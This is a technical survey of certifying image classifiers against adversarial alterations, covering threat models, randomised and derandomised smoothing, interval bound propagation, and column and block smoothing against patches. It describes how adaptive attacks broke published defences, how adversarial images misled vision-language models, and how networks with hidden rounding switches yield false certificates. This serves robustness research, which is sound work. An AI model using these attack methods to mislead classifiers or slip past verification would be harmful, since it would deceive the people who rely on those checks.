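# Derandomised smoothing and interval bound propagation for certifying image classifiers

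## What it means to certify an image classifier

Derandomised smoothing and interval bound propagation are two methods for proving that a limited change to a picture cannot alter an image classifier's answer. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "the digit 8". It computes a score for every class and returns the one with the highest score.

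Someone who knows how such a network computes its scores can work out a small alteration to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return the wrong class. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting *adversarial example* as an image $x$ of class $y$ plus a crafted perturbation $\delta$, usually of bounded size, such that the classifier $f$ gives $f(x+\delta) = \hat{y}$ with $\hat{y} \neq y$.

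Small alterations to an image have been known to fool neural networks for more than a decade, and they still do. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered photographs by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps and asked Qwen3-VL, a network that answers in words, questions about them. In 38% of cases it named an object from a different photograph that the attackers had picked, confirmed that the object was there, and denied that the real one was. These attackers had full access to the network. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without such access, using alterations computed on public image encoders. They call the problem "largely unsolved". Research on proving that a network resists such alterations mostly concerns plain classifiers,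 whose fixed list of classes makes it easy to state what should stay the same.

### Threat models

No useful classifier can give the same answer under every change to an image, since an attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one. A proof therefore starts from a *threat model*, the set of changes the attacker may make. Most threat models use a norm, a formula that combines the changes to all the pixels into one number. The attacker may make any changes that keep this number within a limit called the *perturbation radius*, written as epsilon for the L-infinity norm.

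A 32 by 32 colour image, for example, has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1.

| Threat model | What has a limit | Example on a 32 by 32 image |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | The largest change to any one number | All 3,072 numbers may move, each by up to 8/255 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | At radius 0.5, one number may move by 0.5, or all of them by about 2.3/255 |
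| L1 | The sum of the sizes of the changes | At radius 1, one number may move by 1, or ten numbers by 0.1 each |
| L0 | How many pixels change | Any 10 pixels, anywhere, may take any colour |
| Square patch | Where the changed pixels lie | The 25 pixels of one 5 by 5 square may take any colour |

Radii under different norms are not comparable. Changing every input value by 8/255 is an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius in the table. A proof for the table's L2 radius would therefore cover L-infinity changes only up to 2.3/255.

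The patch model represents attacks on physical objects. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, argue that whole-image changes are unrealistic for these attacks, because the attacker works with stickers or paint and can reach only a small part of the scene. The attacker chooses both the colours and the position of the patch, and a 5 by 5 square has 784 possible positions on a 32 by 32 image. A proof against the square also covers any other shape that fits inside it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, treat the patch as an L0 attack whose pixels have to be neighbours. Certifying against any 25 changed pixels would therefore also cover the square, but it would be wasteful, because there are about $10^{50}$ ways to choose 25 pixels and only 784 ways to place the square.

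In all of these threat models, the attacker usually knows everything about the network, including its parameters. The proof does not depend on keeping the network secret.

### Why attacks are not enough

One way to test a classifier's robustness is to attack it. Standard attacks compute which way to change each pixel to raise the network's error, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one.

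*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack failing to find a misclassified image that exists. The test used a small network and a handwritten eight, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. Exhaustive search found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two.

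Defences against patches had the same problem. Chiang and colleagues examined two that clean up the picture before the network classifies it. *Local gradient smoothing* dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because adversarial patches tend to be jagged. *Digital watermarking* masks dense regions where small changes would strongly affect the network's error. Both seemed to work against a standard attack that did not account for the clean-up. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 78% with local gradient smoothing and 56% with digital watermarking when the patches measured 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture.

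Chiang and colleagues then adapted the attack to account for the clean-up. For local gradient smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing step. Digital watermarking uses masking, which has no usable gradient, so they computed gradients as if that step left the picture unchanged. Accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. With patches of 60 by 60 pixels, it fell from 71% to 3% and from 45% to 5%. The attackers could place patches only in the corners of the picture, which considerably favours the defence.

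The two defences matter now mainly because they led Chiang and colleagues to look for a proof, but defences have kept failing since. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) adds a recent example, in which a standard battery of attacks succeeded on 52% of images and an attack tailored to the defence succeeded on more than 85%. By mid-2025 AI agents could break some defences unaided, and the strongest ensemble in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 37% of the real-world defences in the benchmark.

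### Certificates and the two accuracies

A *certificate* is a proof, for one image and one threat model, that the predicted class cannot change. Write $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $B(x)$ for the set of all images the attacker can reach from $x$. If the classifier predicts $c$, the certificate has to establish that

$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} \big[ f_c(x') - f_{c'}(x') \big] > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } c'.$$

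In words, the predicted class scores higher than every other class even on the image most favourable to the attacker. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) states the problem in this form for correct predictions. Computing the exact minimum, called *complete verification*, always determines whether this condition holds, but the problem is NP-complete, and complete methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Most methods instead compute a provable lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the bound may be too loose.

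Certificates also differ in whether they can be wrong. A *deterministic certificate* is always correct, while a *probabilistic certificate* is based on random samples and may be wrong with a small probability that the user fixes beforehand, such as 0.1%.

Papers sum up a classifier with two percentages. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it gets right and that also have a certificate for the stated threat model. In an imaginary example with ten test images and a 5 by 5 patch, the classifier is right on images 1 to 7, and the method finds certificates for images 1 to 5 and image 8. Clean accuracy is then 70% and certified accuracy is 50%. Images 6 and 7 don't count towards certified accuracy because they have no certificate, and image 8 doesn't count because its certificate is for a wrong answer.

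Now suppose somebody attacks images 6 and 7, and finds a patch that changes the prediction for image 6 but none that does so for image 7. Accuracy under attack is 60%. The true robust accuracy is either 50% or 60%, depending on whether image 7 has an adversarial patch that nobody has found. True robust accuracy is always at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

Neither percentage shows how much accuracy was lost in making the classifier provable. An ordinary network, trained without regard to proofs, might have classified nine of the ten images correctly. In that case, making the classifier provable lowered accuracy from 90% to 70%, and the drop from 70% to 50% comes from correct answers that still lack a proof. Some papers, including that of Gowal and colleagues, report a *verified error rate* instead, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.

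### Bounding and voting

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the network's outputs for all allowed images at once. Each pixel enters as a range instead of a single value, and interval arithmetic turns the ranges at one layer into ranges at the next, until every class score has a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound of the predicted class is above the upper bound of every other class, no allowed image can change the prediction, and the certificate is deterministic. But the ranges also include many values the network could never produce. On an ordinary network they soon grow too wide to prove anything, so Gowal and colleagues trained networks whose ranges stay narrow. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this approach changes how one trains the network, restricts its design, and needs more computation as the model grows.

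Smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing the inside of the network. It makes many altered copies of the picture, with noise added or most of the pixels hidden, and a network called the *base classifier* labels each copy. The *smoothed classifier* returns the class with the most votes, and the certificate applies to this result, not to the base classifier. The proof limits how far an attacker can shift the vote. Suppose there are 32 copies and a patch can appear in at most 8 of them. If all 8 switch from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 16, so a lead of 17 votes is safe whatever the patch looks like. Many versions of smoothing have too many possible copies to evaluate them all, so they use a sample, and their certificates are probabilistic. *Derandomised smoothing* keeps the number of possible copies small enough to evaluate every one, which makes the certificate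 deterministic. Both kinds require the base classifier to recognise things from altered pictures, and both run the network many times for each answer.

### The datasets

Certification papers report their results on a handful of standard collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Accuracy of one constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 10 | about 10% |
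| CIFAR-10 | 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 by 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 64 by 64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | usually 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last column gives a baseline for comparison. A classifier that returns the same class for every picture is immune to all attacks, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy. A certified accuracy of 6% would be below this baseline on CIFAR-10, but sixty times the baseline on ImageNet.

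Krizhevsky created CIFAR-10 with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, and set aside 10,000 of its 60,000 images for testing. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 500 training images for each of its 200 classes. ImageNet is much larger: *ASP* (2023) counts 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Experiments at that scale take a lot of computation, so Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank all of ImageNet's images but kept every class in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*.

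In the summary of a certification paper, "ImageNet" can mean pictures with a twelfth as many pixels as usual. The share of a picture that a patch covers also depends on the picture's size. A 42 by 42 pixel patch covers 2% of a 299 by 299 picture, a size some networks use, and 3.5% of a 224 by 224 one.

### Two limits of every certificate

A certificate covers only its own threat model. Cullen and colleagues give the example of rotating or shifting the picture, which changes nearly every pixel and so is unlikely to stay within a norm-based limit. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this gap with changes that were large by the L2 norm but smooth and almost neutral in colour, so that the picture still looked natural. Against a smoothed classifier, these changes pushed the picture so far into a wrong class that the altered picture received its own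 certificate. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had larger certified radii on average than unaltered ones at every noise level tested, for instance 0.22 against 0.14 at the lowest. On ImageNet, their average radius roughly matched that of unaltered pictures only at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30) and was much smaller at the highest (0.64 against 1.04).

Those certificates were all correct, since each proved that no further small alteration to the picture would change the classifier's wrong answer. But the attackers had already made a larger alteration, so a certificate on an incoming picture is no evidence that the picture is unaltered.

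A stable answer can still be wrong, as when a constant classifier gives every image the same label. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by comparing each answer with a known label, which is possible only on a test set.

A subtler problem arises when the threat model allows changes that alter what the picture shows, because the certificate then requires the classifier to keep an answer that may no longer be right. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4 and altered digits within that radius until people read them as different digits. The classifier mostly kept its old answers, as its certificates required. It agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.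 A radius of 0.4 lets every pixel move two fifths of the way from black to white, which is enough to redraw a digit. The radii used for colour photographs, a few 255ths, leave far less room for this. With patches, the problem depends on where the square lands, because a patch that covers most of the object leaves little for anyone to recognise.

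## Where randomness enters smoothing and what removing it changes

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the procedure that most later work on randomised smoothing follows. It certifies against L2 changes. Each altered copy is the image $x$ plus Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, which means a separate random number for every input value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that the base classifier $f$ is most likely to give on such a copy:

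$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big].$$

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 by 224 colour image with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has an L2 norm of about 194, while the certified radii are mostly below 3.

### From the vote to a radius

Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning class on a noisy copy of the image $x$. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to $x$, the noisy copies follow the same Gaussian distribution, but centred on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. When $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two distributions largely overlap, so $p$ cannot fall far.

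Cohen and colleagues worked out how far it can fall. Of all base classifiers that give the winning class with probability $p$ around $x$, the worst one divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. With this classifier, the winner's probability on the attacked image is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The winner keeps more than half the vote as long as

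$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The certified radius is about $\sigma$ when the winning class has 84% of the vote, $2.33\sigma$ at 99%, and zero at 50%. This result holds for any base classifier, and no larger radius would hold for all of them.

This formula treats all the remaining votes as if they went to a single rival. If the runner-up's probability $q$ is known to be smaller than $1-p$, the radius is larger:

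$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network under Gaussian noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate.
3. Compute from this count a lower confidence bound on $p$. The bound exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$, normally 0.001.
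4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The bound on $p$ is then about 0.989, and the radius is 1.145. If $p$ were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so the uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%.

The failure probability comes entirely from the confidence bound. The radius formula is a theorem, and a wrong candidate normally leads to an abstention because its true share of the vote is below one half. A certificate can be false only if an unlucky sample puts the bound above the true $p$. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images with a failure probability of at most 0.001 each, so the expected number of false certificates in that set is at most 0.5.

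Sampling also affects predictions made without a radius. For these, the procedure draws fewer copies and abstains if the two leading classes are too close to separate. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image, within a correct certified radius, so that the vote is close to a tie. The true winner stays the same, but the sampled classifier often abstains.

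### The ceiling on sampled radii

The uncertainty costs far more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all $n$ samples agree, the best lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001,

$$0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81.$$

No image can therefore get a radius above about $3.8\sigma$, even if the base classifier returns the same class for every input, which makes the true radius infinite. More samples raise this ceiling only slightly, from about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 samples to about $4.35\sigma$ with a million.

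In plots of certified accuracy against radius, accuracy drops suddenly to zero at the ceiling. For example, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports that the standard procedure with $\sigma = 0.25$ certified 46.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1, because the ceiling is 0.95.

### Counting instead of estimating

Derandomised smoothing labels every possible copy of the image, so $p$ can be found by counting. This is impossible with Gaussian noise, which has far too many possible values. Ablation, which hides all but a chosen part of the image, produces a finite number of copies, but the number depends on how one chooses the part to keep.

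Levine and Feizi earlier used ablation against L0 attacks. On MNIST, their best version kept 45 of the 784 pixels, chosen independently. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to do this, so they had to sample from them. Against patches, they could keep neighbouring pixels instead. In column smoothing, each copy of the image keeps one vertical band, and an MNIST image has only 28 positions for the band. The base classifier can therefore label all 28 copies, which gives the exact vote.

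Counting all the votes instead of sampling them removes both the failure probability and the estimation error. A certificate therefore no longer needs extra votes to cover that error, and the classifier never has to abstain because the sample was too small. Knowing the votes for every class brings two further gains.

**A margin in place of a majority.** Write $\Delta$ for the attackable share, the largest fraction of copies in which the attacker's pixels can appear. Sampling methods commonly estimate only the winner's share and assign all other votes to one imaginary rival. They then need

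$$p > 0.5 + \Delta.$$

A full count gives the runner-up's real share $q$. The attacker can shrink the lead by at most $2\Delta$, so it is enough that

$$p - q > 2\Delta.$$

The two conditions are the same when $q = 1-p$. When the losing votes are spread over several classes, the margin condition is easier to meet. Suppose again that a patch can reach 8 of 32 copies, and that the winner has 20 votes, the runner-up has 3, and other classes share the remaining 9. The majority condition fails because it requires at least 25 votes. But if the attacker moves 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads by 12 to 11, so the margin condition gives a certificate.

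Levine and Feizi let each copy vote for every class whose score passes a threshold. The scores add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.3 a copy can vote for up to three classes or for none. A strip that shows only background therefore need not add a vote for an arbitrary class. Under the majority condition, abstaining would not help, because every vote the winner does not get counts for the imaginary rival.

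### Which gain matters most

Levine and Feizi separated these effects for 5 by 5 patches, using 5,000 validation images from each dataset. They ran three versions of column smoothing: random sampling, a full count with one vote per copy, and a full count with a threshold of 0.3. The table gives each version's certified accuracy at its best band width.

| Dataset | Random sampling | Full count, one vote per copy | Full count with threshold |
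|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.38% (width 6) | 57.36% (width 4) | 58.08% (width 4) |
| MNIST | 16.32% (width 6) | 22.20% (width 6) | 53.22% (width 2) |

Levine and Feizi attribute the gain of about seven points on CIFAR-10 to derandomisation alone. However, the sampled version also used the majority condition, while the full count used the margin condition, and this change of condition probably accounts for nearly all of the gain.

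The sampled version estimated $p$ from 10,000 copies and allowed a 5% failure probability. Near the majority threshold, the resulting confidence bound is about 0.7 percentage points below the observed share. On a 32-pixel-wide image, which has 32 band positions, the true share changes in steps of 1/32, or 3.1 points. An image that meets the majority condition by a single band position will therefore nearly always be certified by the sampled version too.

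The results for different band widths fit this explanation. The full count with one vote per copy beats sampling by 12.8 points at width 1, 7.8 points at width 4 and 2.6 points at width 11, although the estimation error hardly changes with width. A one-pixel strip is hard to recognise, so wrong votes are likely to scatter over many classes, which is when the margin condition helps most.

The threshold has by far the largest effect on MNIST. At a strip width of 2, it raises certified accuracy from 19.22% to 53.22% and clean accuracy from 72.80% to 96.78%. Levine and Feizi suggest that many strips of a handwritten digit are entirely black, whereas a strip of a photograph always contains something. A base classifier that must name a class for every black strip adds many meaningless votes to the count. On CIFAR-10, the threshold adds less than one point.

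### Better statistics for sampled votes

Sampling methods can also use the margin condition, but they then need confidence bounds for all classes that hold simultaneously. The usual way to ensure this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed failure probability equally among the classes. With 1,000 classes and a total failure probability of 0.001, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million, which makes the bounds loose.

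*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of bounds by grouping classes. The method uses a small first sample to identify the winner and the runner-up, then puts all other classes into one group. If this group has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes classes out of it and treats them separately. It then computes one bound per group from a second sample. On ImageNet, this usually leaves three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes. With 10,000 samples and a class that has about half the vote, the allowance for error falls from roughly 2.4 percentage points to 1.8.

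The margin matters most when no class has a majority. If the winner has 45% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, the two-class formula gives a radius of $0.58\sigma$, while the standard procedure abstains. In the ImageNet test by Delattre and colleagues, the grouping combined the strengths of the two older methods. Of those two, the single bound on the winner does better at small radii, and separate bounds for all classes do better at large ones. Delattre and colleagues present a second, larger radius that depends on how steeply the base classifier's scores change near the image, but they can only estimate this steepness, so that radius is not a certificate.

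*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each image. The choice must not change under attack, so the method certifies it with a second smoothed model. The certificate is still probabilistic, with the failure probability split equally between the two models. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 is a fifth higher than with earlier methods that adapt the noise, and inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

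*RRISE* (2026) describes methods that stop sampling once the radius is stable, or that use fewer samples on easy images. These methods reduce the computation needed for certificates but don't make them exact. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise analytically through a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. The approximation can differ from the network, so the resulting radius is a certificate for the network only if a proof also bounds the difference.

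In the column smoothing test, a sampled vote with a bound for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes would, by the arithmetic above, certify most of the images that the full count certifies. Copies could also abstain once every real rival class has its own bound. Sampling would still have a nonzero failure probability, however, and it cannot raise the maximum Gaussian radius by much. Column smoothing also has only 32 copies to label, so there is no reason to sample them. The per-class bounds are useful mainly where counting every copy is impossible, as with Gaussian noise.

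### How exact a deterministic certificate is

The proofs behind certificates use real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 and $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1.

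Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits rounding to produce false certificates for randomised smoothing. It subtracts 210/255 from a noisy input, adds it back, and tests whether the input has changed. The input nearly always comes back unchanged if the noise was added to 210/255, but less than half the time if it was added to 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier predicts the other class at 0, only 0.82 away. They extended the method to images and constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, even though every image had an adversarial example within distance 1.

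They also provide a repair, which rounds each noisy image to whole brightness steps and draws these rounded values directly, using random integers, so that adding the noise causes no uncontrolled rounding. The false certificate around 210/255 shrinks to a radius of 0.6, which is correct. If all images share one set of noise samples, the repair raises the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. On the ordinary networks they tested, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that rounding rarely matters unless somebody has designed the network to exploit it, but the repair is fast enough to use anyway.

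Certificates based on bounds have the same weakness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that contradict the certificates of two verifiers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) then attacked unaltered test images by searching at the edge of the certified radius, where a rounding error can decide the outcome. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, a verifier based on integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images against a change the attackers had already found. The size of the change was also rounded in this test, which favours the attacker. Against linear classifiers, success rates fell from around 50% to around 5% when the attackers had to prove that the change was small enough.

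Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is an unreliable fix because rounding errors grow with the number of operations. Jin and colleagues could construct cases that defeat a margin of 0.1. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With it, none of their attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded.

Outward rounding guarantees that IBP's bounds contain the exact real-number output, but a deployed network computes a rounded output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that IBP covers the deployed output if IBP uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. Otherwise, the guarantee can fail. They hid switches in an MNIST network that react to the computing environment, so that one version had 98.11% accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic and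 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the switches. The attack requires control over the network's parameters, so it concerns anyone certifying a network that somebody else supplied.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code has a computer-checked proof. The proof rules out rounding errors in the certifier but not in the network, where they can still make a certificate false. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked the certifier's certificates on three normally trained networks and found no false ones for test images at the usual radii. After he altered the parameters to magnify rounding errors, at least 7.9% of the certificates on CIFAR-10 were false.

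Murray also measured how much accounting for the network's rounding lowers certified accuracy. In 64-bit arithmetic, it made no difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 36% to 28% with his own method and from 41% to 3% with GPUPoly, a verifier that passes bounds through the network layer by layer as IBP does, but with tighter bounds.

Derandomised column smoothing is less vulnerable to rounding errors. Its certificate compares whole numbers of votes, and its proof requires only that the base classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same copy. Rounding inside the base classifier therefore does not invalidate the certificate if it is the same every time.

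Derandomised smoothing may still give different results between runs on a graphics processor. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that these chips can add numbers in a varying order, and that this alone can change the predicted class of an unaltered image close to a decision boundary. A copy of the image that the patch does not touch could then change its vote between runs. Fixing the order of operations removes the problem. Otherwise, the certificate requires the winning class to lead by two extra votes for every untouched copy that might switch to the runner-up.

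## Column and block smoothing against patches

Besides column smoothing, Levine and Feizi designed block smoothing, in which each copy of the image keeps one square of $s$ by $s$ pixels instead of a vertical band of width $s$.

### The algorithm

For an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, column smoothing works as follows:

1. Make one copy for each of the $w$ columns where the band can start. A band that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge.
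2. Replace every pixel outside the band with a special null value.
3. Run the base classifier on the copy to get a score for every class.
4. Give one vote to each class whose score reaches a threshold $\theta$.
5. Add up the votes $n_c$ for each class $c$ over all copies, and return the class with the most. If classes tie, return the one with the lowest number in the list of classes.

Block smoothing follows the same steps, but the block can start at any of the $hw$ pixels and wraps around in both directions. A CIFAR-10 image therefore has 32 column copies or 1,024 block copies.

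Because the bands wrap around the image, every pixel appears in exactly $s$ of them. Without wrap-around, a band would have only $w-s+1$ positions, and a pixel at the edge would appear in fewer copies than a pixel in the middle. The drawback is that $s-1$ of the copies show two separate strips from opposite edges of the image.

The null value marks a pixel as hidden. Black would be ambiguous, because real images also contain black pixels. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) solves this by doubling the number of colour channels, from three to six for colour images. A grey pixel of brightness $v$ becomes the pair $(v, 1-v)$, and a hidden pixel becomes $(0,0)$. The pair adds up to 1 for every real shade, so $(0,0)$ can only mean a hidden pixel. This precaution seems unnecessary in practice, since *Certified Patch Robustness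 via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the results with hidden pixels set to zero. The certificate holds either way, because it requires only that hidden pixels cannot influence the base classifier.

The base classifier can be any network that accepts such copies. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used ResNet-18, a common image network, with a six-channel input. They trained it on ablated images, using the same random band position for every image in a batch. The patch size is needed only for the certificate, not for training or prediction.

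### Why a large enough lead is safe

Suppose an $m$ by $m$ patch covers columns $i$ to $i+m-1$. A band that starts at column $x$ covers columns $x$ to $x+s-1$. The two overlap only if

$$i-s+1 \;\le\; x \;\le\; i+m-1,$$

and $m+s-1$ starting columns meet this condition. If some of them lie to the left of the image, the wrap-around moves them to the right edge without changing their number. A block has to overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically, so the patch touches at most $(m+s-1)^2$ block positions. Write $T$ for the number of copies the patch can touch:

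$$T_{\text{column}} = m+s-1, \qquad T_{\text{block}} = (m+s-1)^2.$$

In the copies that the patch does not touch, null values cover the whole patch, so the base classifier receives the same input as before the attack and casts the same votes. In each of the $T$ touched copies, the attacker can at worst remove a vote from the leading class $c$ and add one to a rival $c'$, so the lead of $c$ over $c'$ shrinks by at most $2T$. This bound still holds if the classifier can vote for several classes on one copy, because each class gets at most one vote per copy.

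If the lead is exactly $2T$, the attacker may be able to force a tie, and the class numbers then decide the result. The exact condition for a certificate is therefore

$$n_c \;\ge\; \max_{c' \neq c}\big[\, n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}_{c > c'} \,\big] + 2T.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_{c>c'}$ is 1 if the leader has a higher class number than the rival, and so would lose a tie, and 0 otherwise. The leader needs a lead of $2T$ if it wins ties and $2T+1$ if it loses them.

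The column proof uses the patch's width but not its height. A column certificate against a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image therefore also covers a stripe 5 pixels wide and 32 high, which has 160 pixels instead of 25. It does not cover a horizontal line 25 pixels wide and one pixel high, which has as many pixels as the square but touches 28 of the 32 bands when $s=4$.

### An example on CIFAR-10

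With a 5 by 5 patch and bands of width 4, the patch touches $5+4-1 = 8$ of the 32 copies. For certification, the top class must lead by at least 16 votes, or 17 if it would lose a tie.

| Votes | Lead | Worst result after an attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 4, 4, 3 | 17 | 13 to 12 for the leader | Yes |
| 20, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 12 to 12 | Only if the leader wins ties |
| 19, 7, 4, 2 | 12 | 15 to 11 for the rival | No |

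The image in the top row would fail the majority condition, which requires more than 24 of the 32 votes, because the leading class has 21.

One vote count can certify an image against many patch sizes. A lead of $L$ votes is safe against every patch with $2(m+s-1) < L$, or $2(m+s-1) \le L$ if the leader wins ties. The image with 21 votes is certified up to $m=5$. A unanimous vote of 32 to 0 is safe up to $m=12$, or 13 if the leader wins ties.

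Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, derived the general limits. Column smoothing cannot certify against a square patch wider than half the image (a quarter of the area, if the image is square), and block smoothing cannot certify against one that covers more than half the area. They also object that a defender has to know the patch size, which they consider unrealistic. For column smoothing, this objection is only partly right. The prediction does not use the patch size, and the method can report the largest safe size for each image, but the user still has to judge whether a real patch would be larger than that.

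The proof also assumes a single patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises this assumption for medical images, where artefacts may lie in several regions. Two separate 5 by 5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 bands, so they could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie.

### Why neighbouring pixels are better than scattered ones

The natural baseline is the scattered ablation that Levine and Feizi had developed against L0 attacks. Each copy keeps $k$ pixels chosen at random from all $d$ pixels of the image. If the attacker controls $\rho$ pixels, the share of possible copies that contain at least one of them is

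$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The fraction is the probability that all $k$ kept pixels are among the $d-\rho$ pixels the attacker does not control. For a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 1,024 and $\rho$ is 25.

| What each copy keeps | Pixels kept | Share of copies the patch can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 25 | 46.5% |
| Scattered pixels | 50 | 71.8% |
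| Scattered pixels | 128 | 96.6% |
| Band of width 1 | 32 | 15.6% |
| Band of width 4 | 128 | 25.0% |
| Block of 12 by 12 | 144 | 25.0% |

The shares differ so much because of how the patch's pixels are distributed among the copies. Each of the 25 pixels appears in 4 of the 32 bands of width 4, which makes 100 appearances, all in the same 8 copies. If every copy kept 128 scattered pixels instead, the copies would still contain about three patch pixels on average, but nearly all of them would contain at least one. The certificate has to treat a copy as lost if it contains any patch pixels, so it is better for those pixels to be concentrated in a few copies.

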